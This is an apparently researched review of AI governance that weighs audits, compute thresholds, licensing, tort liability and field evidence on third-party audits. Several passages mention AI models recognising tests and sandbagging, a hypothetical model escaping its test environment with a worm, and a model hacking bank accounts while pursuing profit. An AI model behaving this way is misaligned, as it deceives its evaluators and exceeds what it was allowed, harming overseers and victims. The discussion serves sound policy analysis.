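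Brundage and colleagues describe several ways that an accurate audit of a model can still mislead people about the company. An auditor may examine the flagship product while employees use a riskier version internally. The developer may loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools after the audit. A model that behaves safely in a conversation may do harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps on its own. An annual audit, as in Illinois, suits things that change slowly, such as a company's procedures for approving a release. Brundage and colleagues would add a review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day.

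### How reliable the tests are

Deeper access is of limited use if the tests are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models may recognise tests, which would make a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that a test would detect it 90% of the time if the model behaved as it does in real use. Safe models always pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass should lower the chance of a dangerous capability from 10% to about 1%. If a dangerous model also has a 50% chance of recognising the test and underperforming, the test detects only 45% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%.

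This problem strengthens the case for white-box access. An AAL-2 auditor would use a model's internals to look for "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. But Casper and colleagues describe techniques for reading a model's internal representations as imperfect and still under development.

Audits also have weaknesses unrelated to whether a model recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues point out that test questions sometimes end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Red-teaming results depend on the skill of the people trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Scores also vary with how the questions are worded and how much computing power the model may use to answer. A model that fails a task in an audit may succeed at it for a more persistent user.

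An inconclusive test can still change what a company does. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they couldn't rule out from their tests that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that released models unless a test had proved them dangerous would have seen no reason for extra caution in the same results.

### Why laws count training computation

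Compute thresholds avoid many of these difficulties because they don't require anyone to test a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using training computation as a proxy for risk. They rely on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to make fewer prediction errors when trained with more computation. Models that make fewer errors are usually more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if it malfunctions or someone misuses it.

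The measure also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Training computation also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip released in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in ten weeks would take about 5,300 of these chips, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

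Hooker (2024), a computer scientist who led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, rejects fixed compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. She gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters (weights). This comparison is suggestive but indirect, because training computation also depends on the amount of data, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use a great deal of computation.

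Her other objections don't depend on that comparison. No government has justified setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can be sure the threshold is in the right place. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already occur in models far below it. The rules are also unclear about which operations count, so developers have room to report a lower figure.

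Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call training computation an imperfect proxy for risk and say that it shouldn't determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. But they disagree with Hooker about what a threshold is for, and think regulators should use it as an initial filter to identify models that need closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the same role, although it describes computation as an even less direct proxy for risk than capabilities.

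Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a threshold selects 20 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. The threshold is a useful filter because it cuts the number of models a regulator must examine by 90% and still selects most of the dangerous ones. For an office with 36 evaluators, like the EU's, that reduction could determine whether it can examine models properly at all. The threshold is too inaccurate to settle which models are dangerous, since it selects 12 safe models and misses two dangerous ones. A critic could object that the two missed models might do the most harm, or that the next year's threshold will miss five. The second objection depends on how quickly the filter becomes less accurate.

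### How quickly a threshold erodes

As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that first took 10^25 operations will take 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the same capability will take 2.8 × 10^23. Both figures are well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a newcomer could train a model with that capability without triggering the presumption of systemic risk.

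The table extends the calculation to other published rates. The last column gives the time until a thousandth of the original computation is enough.

| Yearly fall in required computation | Operations needed after two years | A100 chips needed for a ten-week run | Years until a thousandth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 590 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 150 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 53 | 3.0 |
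| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^22 | 13 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 | 1.7 |

At the slowest of these rates, a regulator would have to revise the threshold every few years. At the fastest, someone with two chips could match the original model within two years, and no practical threshold would cover them.

The estimate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and assumed that

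C = k ln F + b

where F is the training computation, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. Using one generation at a time, they estimated a rate of 4, 5 or 20, depending on the generation. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no erosion, to 50.

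*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level, and a weighted average gives a 60-fold fall. The post's forecast for the following year is a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

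Older estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, all close to 3 or 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research organisation where Ho works, found published estimates from 1.1 to 300. It gives 10 as a guess, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warns that fitting a line to only a few models can produce absurd results, such as 30,000 a year.

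Part of the disagreement is about whether to count distilled models, which are small models trained on the answers of a stronger one to reduce computation. Ho and colleagues left them out to isolate the effect of a model's own training. A regulator worried about copies of a dangerous model made with little computation would want to include them. But distillation works only after somebody has built the stronger model, probably with a training run large enough to exceed the threshold. A threshold may therefore identify the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but miss many of those who follow. The last column of the table is a rough guide to how much warning the first model would give.

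The rate may also depend on scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the gains keep growing with scale, a rate measured on small models may not hold near 10^25 operations.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time because developers keep using more computation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The threshold could then cover many models that are no longer unusual while missing small ones that match the leading models of 2024. Lowering it would cover the small models but add to the regulator's workload, and raising it would do the reverse.

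Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically to select a fixed percentile of each year's models, together with an index of several measures of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, also recommends moving thresholds. A percentile would keep the number of selected models manageable. A percentile makes less sense if the concern is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because that ability doesn't become safer when most new models have it. The ability could become less dangerous if society built better defences, and Heim and Koessler give this as a reason a threshold might rise.

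### Computation after training

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as multiplying the training computation by 5 to 20, although fine-tuning usually uses only about 1% as much computation as the main run. The EU AI Act counts this extra computation towards its threshold of 10^25 operations, but this makes little difference to the total. A model trained with 10^24 operations and fine-tuned with another 1% reaches 1.01 × 10^24, about a tenth of the threshold. If the improvements are equivalent to 20 times as much training computation, the model performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold.

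A user can raise performance further by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, although an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more computation. A threshold that included this computation would have to depend on how people use the model, which a regulator can't know before release. One option the paper considers is to keep the main threshold and add a smaller one.

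Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the compute used in the main training run, partly because scaling laws describe that stage. Their case has since weakened. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although larger training runs still help. The main run is still the easiest stage to measure, but it now accounts for less of a model's capabilities.

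### Checking computation on the chip

Enforcing a compute threshold also requires knowing how much computation a developer has used. Regulators now depend largely on the developer's own figures, which they might compare with a cloud provider's records. On-chip verification would reduce this dependence by providing evidence from the hardware. In one design, each chip signs a record of its work with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. An inspector could then check that the record was genuine without seeing the model.

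Inspectors could look for hidden training runs by checking a sample of a company's chips. If a company used 1% of its chips for a hidden run and inspectors checked the records of 300 chips chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one chip from that run. This assumes that they have a complete list of the company's chips and that nobody has tampered with the records. A company determined to cheat would try to violate those assumptions, for example by buying chips in secret.

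Brundage and colleagues include hardware verification only in AAL-4, which they consider infeasible today. Even at that level, inspectors would destroy hardware samples to look for tampering and reward whistleblowers who reported undeclared chips. Some components already work on a small scale. The British AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tested software that uses a protected area of Nvidia's H100 chips to let an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing secrets to each other. So far they have used it only on small models that aren't in commercial use. The software keeps a test confidential but doesn't prove how much computation a company has used elsewhere.

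Better chips also wouldn't stop a compute threshold from becoming less effective as dangerous models need less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposed mechanisms, treats this falling requirement as the most widely discussed threat to the approach. Even a perfectly accurate count of operations is of little help to a regulator if a dangerous model needs very few of them. On-chip verification is therefore most valuable to people who expect the requirement to fall slowly, or who want to monitor the very largest training runs, as a treaty between the United States and China might require.

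### From a working test to less harm

An audit that works technically may still do little to reduce harm. The share of risk that audits remove, r in the earlier formula for their value, is roughly

r = d × a × s

where d is the share of dangerous models that auditors detect, a is the chance that the developer then fixes the problem, and s is the share of the total risk that comes from developers the law covers. If auditors detect 80% of dangerous models, developers fix half of the problems, and covered developers account for 60% of the risk, audits remove 24% of it.

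Technical research on audits mostly studies how many of a model's problems auditors can find. Suppose auditors find 40% of the problems and developers fix 30% of those, so that 12% of all problems are found and fixed. If deeper access to the model let auditors find 80%, that figure would double to 24%, but it would also double if developers were persuaded to fix twice as many of the problems that auditors already find. A laboratory test can't show whether developers would do so, since that depends on penalties, competition, and who pays the auditor. Compute thresholds also depend on behavior that technical tests can't predict, since a developer may under-report its computation and a regulator may not act on an accurate report.

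## Legal analysis of licensing, audits and liability

Whether a developer fixes the problems an auditor finds depends partly on what a regulator or a court can do if it doesn't. Legal scholars study those powers by reading statutes and past cases, asking how a judge would apply them to a new rule, and comparing the rule with older regimes such as drug approval. Such analysis can show that a policy would fail in court or that nobody could enforce it, but not how much harm it would prevent.

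### How lawyers test a rule

A regulator can act only within the powers a legislature has given it, so lawyers usually begin by asking what authority it has. In the United States, many agencies already have some authority over AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) lists eight, including the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for hiring software. A new AI agency would have to take over some of their powers or coordinate with all of them.

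A rule must also be specific enough for companies to follow. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that build high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" that their products don't discriminate against consumers. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, so a company can't tell which test to run from the general aim of fairness alone. In March 2026, they could not yet judge the Act's effects because Colorado had delayed it until at least June.

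Precise rules can also produce poor results. Under one federal guideline, a hiring tool looks discriminatory if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. Guha and colleagues report that companies often meet this target by discarding information that correlates with race or sex, even though it may be the best predictor of job performance.

Some gaps in a legal definition appear only when someone applies it to a case. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Suppose that a model writes a computer worm and breaks out of its test environment, but engineers delete the worm before it does any damage. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover this event,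 although a regulator could learn much from it. The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 places the reporting duty on the provider of the underlying model. That provider may never learn what a customer's product did.

Finally, a rule has to respect constitutional rights. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, federal courts blocked Hawaii and California laws against election deepfakes because the laws were broad enough to deter parody and satire. The courts might have blocked them even with proof that they reduced deception.

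### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* has eleven authors, including law professors and computer scientists. It criticizes computer scientists for proposing measures that may be illegal, and lawyers for proposing measures that may be technically impossible. It assesses four regimes for technical feasibility and institutional feasibility (whether the government has the capacity to write and administer the rules), but not for political feasibility.

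| Regime | What a developer must do | Information public? | Government review? | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about a system | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | Give the government information about a system | No | Limited | Yes |
| Licensing | Meet set criteria and get permission | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing | Have an auditor verify that it meets rules or standards | No | Yes | No |

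One of the two kinds of "misalignment" that Guha and colleagues look for is a mismatch between a rule and the harm it targets. For example, they found that Wikipedia contained pointers towards making a pandemic pathogen that were much like those a chatbot had given students, so controls on laboratories and materials might achieve more than restrictions on language models. Their comparison used chatbots from 2023 and is now out of date, since by 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons.

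Goals can also conflict. An agency needs data on race to measure racial bias, but American privacy law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. Of 25 federal agencies, 21 said that data problems hindered their assessments of equity.

Guha and colleagues think disclosure works only if people can understand the information, act on it and check it. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of their own AI uses. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition system. The researchers prefer disclosures about how well a system performs, because a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis can use an error rate but can do little with a description of the training data. They also favour adverse event reporting, which the FDA requires for medical devices.

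Registration would support such reporting by giving each model an identity, so that a regulator can tell whether two reports concern the same model. But registration is difficult to enforce. Sponsors of clinical trials must post their results in a federal database, and late reporting can cost them thousands of dollars a day. One study found that almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the rules, yet officials had avoided imposing penalties. A register of AI models could also be very large, since the sharing site Hugging Face already held more than 120,000 when the article was written. Guha and colleagues conclude that registration is most useful when the government needs the information for a particular decision.

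Auditing needs agreed standards, which take time. The FBI and the federal standards institute began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published standards in 1986 and 1993, but American airports did not start taking all ten fingerprints from visitors until 2008. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software before anyone had agreed what to measure, and twice delayed enforcing it. Even with standards, auditors may disagree. In one study, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation.

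Guha and colleagues nevertheless call audits "effective but expensive" and view them more favorably than licensing. They doubt that a federal agency could conduct AI audits itself, as fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. Private auditors could do the work, but their independence is hard to guarantee when the audited company pays them. The researchers therefore recommend that policymakers explore ways to oversee third-party auditors, and advise against creating a new "superagency" for AI.

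### The dispute over licensing

Licensing requires the most work from a regulator, which must judge each model before its release. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarizes the article by Guha and colleagues for policymakers, estimates that setting up an agency and writing its criteria would take months, if not years. Guha and colleagues think these obstacles may make it almost impossible for licensing to reduce the risks of general-purpose models.

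Supporters of licensing often compare it with drug approval. In both cases, the company knows more about its product than buyers do, and tests before sale can prevent injuries. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because a drug maker asks for approval to treat a named disease, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers also update their models often, while a drug's formula stays the same, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

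Both differences have exceptions. Doctors may prescribe a drug for diseases other than the one it was approved for, so the FDA doesn't test every use either. It had also authorised 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, and has begun to let manufacturers agree limited updates with it in advance. Those devices do narrow jobs, such as reading a scan, which makes them easier to test than a chatbot. Speed is another concern. The median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 a standard review took about ten months, but researchers found that the FDA was relying on weaker evidence.

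Nuclear power is a closer match for the largest training runs, which need expensive sites that only a few companies can build. A government could inspect those sites as it inspects reactors. The analogy fails once the model exists, because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied by anyone who obtains them. Partly for this reason, some proposals would require a licence to develop dangerous models as well as to release them. A licence required only at release would come too late if someone had already stolen the model or if it had done damage during testing.

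Licensing also raises a free speech problem, since American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In the 1990s, the US government required an export licence to post some encryption software online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the judges decided it.

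A developer that wants to publish its model's weights could make a similar argument. The government might answer that programmers learn from each other by reading source code, but a person can learn almost nothing by reading billions of weights. The government would have an easier case against a company that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model, because it could present the licence as a rule about a commercial service.

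Federal pre-emption, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law, threatens only licences issued by states. According to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws and in March 2026 urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. But an executive order can't cancel a state law unless Congress has given the president that power. A federal licence would avoid the problem, though the administration opposes that too. Its June 2026 order set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators but expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

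Guha and colleagues share the economists' worry about regulatory capture, and cite research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher probability that a state will license health care occupations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft both called for licensing in 2023, but this is weak evidence of capture, because a company might support the same rule out of real concern about safety. In health care, some studies found that licensing improved the quality of care in occupations that states had not regulated before, while others found that making existing requirements stricter added little.

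### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, already applies to AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. A developer that fails in this duty is negligent and may have to pay for the harm. Courts look at expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice to decide what is reasonable. A company that skips a test its competitors run would therefore be easier to sue, even if no regulation required the test.

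Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this standard to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks it should cover frontier AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing it with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that a court could take this view, but note that judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually stop applying the rule to manufacturers once they have sold the dangerous object.

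The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when nobody can point to a particular mistake. Suppose a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In a negligence case, the victims must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and persuade the court that the danger was foreseeable. Under strict liability they don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to show that the model caused their loss.

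That can be hard under either standard. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. States may also disagree about whether developers are responsible when criminals misuse their models, as they have about gun manufacturers after mass shootings. Lawsuits take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. Some harms, such as interference in an election, may leave no individual with an injury to sue over.

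Defendants may be unable to pay for the largest harms, which is one of Shavell's reasons for preferring regulation. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they think full liability would be unfair. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should fill gaps until regulation arrives and support it afterwards. They would keep tort law because courts can adapt to new facts case by case, and because an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

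### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deserves the main role because it directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people. He accepts that ordinary damages can't deal with catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which compensation would be impossible. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) when the same kind of danger causes a smaller accident.

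The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a developer with $20 billion expects to pay at most 0.01% of $20 billion, or $2 million. Suppose that the same weakness has a 10% chance of causing a survivable accident that does $100 million of damage. To make the developer bear the catastrophic risk as well, a court that heard the smaller case would have to add punitive damages of roughly

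D = p_c × L / p_a

where p_c is the chance of the catastrophe, L is its cost and p_a is the chance of the smaller accident. Here D is 0.0001 × $10 trillion ÷ 0.1, or $10 billion. The developer can pay that, so it now has a financial reason to fix the weakness.

The method works only if warning accidents are fairly common. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, D would be $100 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil therefore also wants compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave that February. That would help only if insurers agreed to sell it, and major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their policies.

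Another objection is that developers might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a $50 million filter that blocked only the smaller accident would save the developer about $1 billion in expected damages. Weil accepts that this is a real problem. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes that courts give heavy weight to how much reducing the smaller risk would also reduce the larger one. A court would award the full amount if halving the risk of the small accident would also halve the risk of the catastrophe, and little if the catastrophic risk would barely change.

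Courts would struggle to calculate this because they would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about such probabilities. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030 have ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. With that range for p_c, the punitive damages in the example could be anywhere from $10 billion to $350 billion.

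The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful. A punitive award of $10 billion on top of $100 million in compensation would be a hundred times as large. A statute that set out the formula in advance would give companies fairer warning, which is one of the Court's concerns, but might not satisfy the others.

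In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that other legal scholars dispute only minor points in his account of current law, but that his proposals are much more controversial. He reports that most of his critics doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that politicians would adopt his ideas, and that fewer object to the proposals on the assumption that the danger is real. If he is right, much of the disagreement is about the probability of catastrophe and political feasibility, which legal expertise can't settle.

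### Private regulators and auditors who make mistakes

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private bodies. Governments would set the result they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

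Private regulators could pay higher salaries than the government, which would ease the shortage of government experts that worries Guha and colleagues. But a company that chooses its own regulator might pick the most lenient one, and the government can prevent that only if it can measure each regulator's results. Counting incidents may work for common harms such as fraud, but not for a catastrophe that should happen less than once a century, so a lax regulator could have an excellent record for decades.

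Mandatory audits raise a similar question about who pays when an auditor wrongly passes a dangerous model. The developer may be able to sue for breach of contract. Whether others can recover damages depends largely on the kind of loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly approved a company's accounts did not owe negligence damages to a lender that had relied on those accounts. The judges feared that one mistake could expose an auditor to unlimited claims from strangers. American courts are more willing to allow claims for physical injury against careless safety inspectors.

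European courts have ruled on a closer parallel. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of a French manufacturer that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or inspect the products, but must act if it sees signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

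Full liability for auditors could make AI audits hard to buy. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000, and few firms would accept that fee if one error could cost them $100 million. With no liability, auditors would have less reason to be thorough. Victims could then fare worst where a clean audit also protects the developer in court, as it can in California. A mistaken audit might weaken their case against the developer without giving them one against the auditor.

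### Lawyers and economists on the same instruments

The legal scholars here disagree with each other as much as with economists. Weil would build AI policy around liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Guha and colleagues warn against rushing into heavy regulation and would start by collecting reports of what goes wrong. Weil reasons much like an economist who wants to tax pollution, while Guerreiro and colleagues, who are economists, favour approval by a regulator.

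Economists and lawyers differ more in what they assume. The model of Guerreiro and colleagues includes a regulator that can order a test and interpret the result. Guha and colleagues ask which agency would do this, whom it would employ and what standard it would apply, and much of their pessimism about licensing comes from these questions. Economic models of liability similarly tend to represent the courts as a probability that the injurer pays. Lawyers break that probability down into foreseeability, causation, limits on damages and the chance of a settlement.

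Legal analysis also has limits, since a large change in the law may have no effect on behaviour. The developer in the earlier example has $20 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and victims win half the time. If a new strict liability law made them certain to win, a lawyer would rightly call this a major change, and the developer's expected payments would double from $100 million to $200 million a year. But the precaution that halves the risk costs $300 million a year and would save the developer only $100 million under the new law, so a company that cared only about profit would still not take it. A lawyer could not learn this from the statute or the case law, because it depends on the developer's assets and the cost of the precaution.

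## Field experiments and rules already in force

No study has yet measured how a frontier AI audit law affects harm, and the audits Illinois will require don't begin until 2028. But researchers have studied audits of factories and hiring software, export controls on chips, licences for midwives and builders, and AI companies' own safety promises. Even the studies of audits reached very different results.

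### Who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required third-party environmental audits of many highly polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution board. Four economists tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

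The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random 233 moved to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning.
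- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably didn't take all the readings. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did.

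Across all the pollutants, the engineers found about 44% of readings above the limit at plants under the old system, while the auditors reported about 16%. At plants under the new system, the figures were 39% and 33%. If every reported violation was real, the auditors caught about a third of the violations under the old system and more than four-fifths under the new one. In the earlier formula for the share of risk that audits remove, this is a large increase in d, the share of problems that auditors detect, and it came from changing incentives without improving the instruments.

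Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system, so the improvement can't be due entirely to better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. An honest report posed the greatest risk to those plants, because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

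The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on honesty. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also influenced the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

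The economists tested the four reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. A more important limit for AI policy is that both groups of plants had audits, so the trial shows what happens when a state improves its audits, not when it introduces them.

Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues. The new audit fee was only about $420 more than plants had been paying, although the repeat visits cost extra. Brundage and colleagues want similar changes for AI, including standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Checking an AI auditor's work would be harder than repeating a pollution reading, because a second auditor would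 need the same version of the model and the same access, and might still get a different result by asking different questions.

### New York City's hiring audits

Under Local Law 144, in force in New York City since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 falls short of the federal 80% guideline on discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

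In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports that 18 of the employers had published an audit and 13 had published the required notice telling applicants about the tool. About 95% of the employers had published no audit, but the data can't show whether all of them were breaking the law.

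The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said that it did not. The researchers could count companies that complied, but they couldn't tell a company that was breaking the law from one that was exempt, a situation they call "null compliance".

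The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work. The study had no comparison group and no measure of discrimination before the law, and according to the paper, nobody can tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

The published audit results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers with bad results had good reason to keep them private. An unfavourable audit could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year. In interviews for a related study, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

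Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would include at least one.

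Missing data makes the published ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the ratio would be 0.64 if none of them advanced (a selection rate for women of 45 ÷ 140, or 32%) and 1.21 if all of them did.

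Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28%. Some auditors had used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator, which cannot be used to measure how a tool treats real people. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data so that others can check the results.

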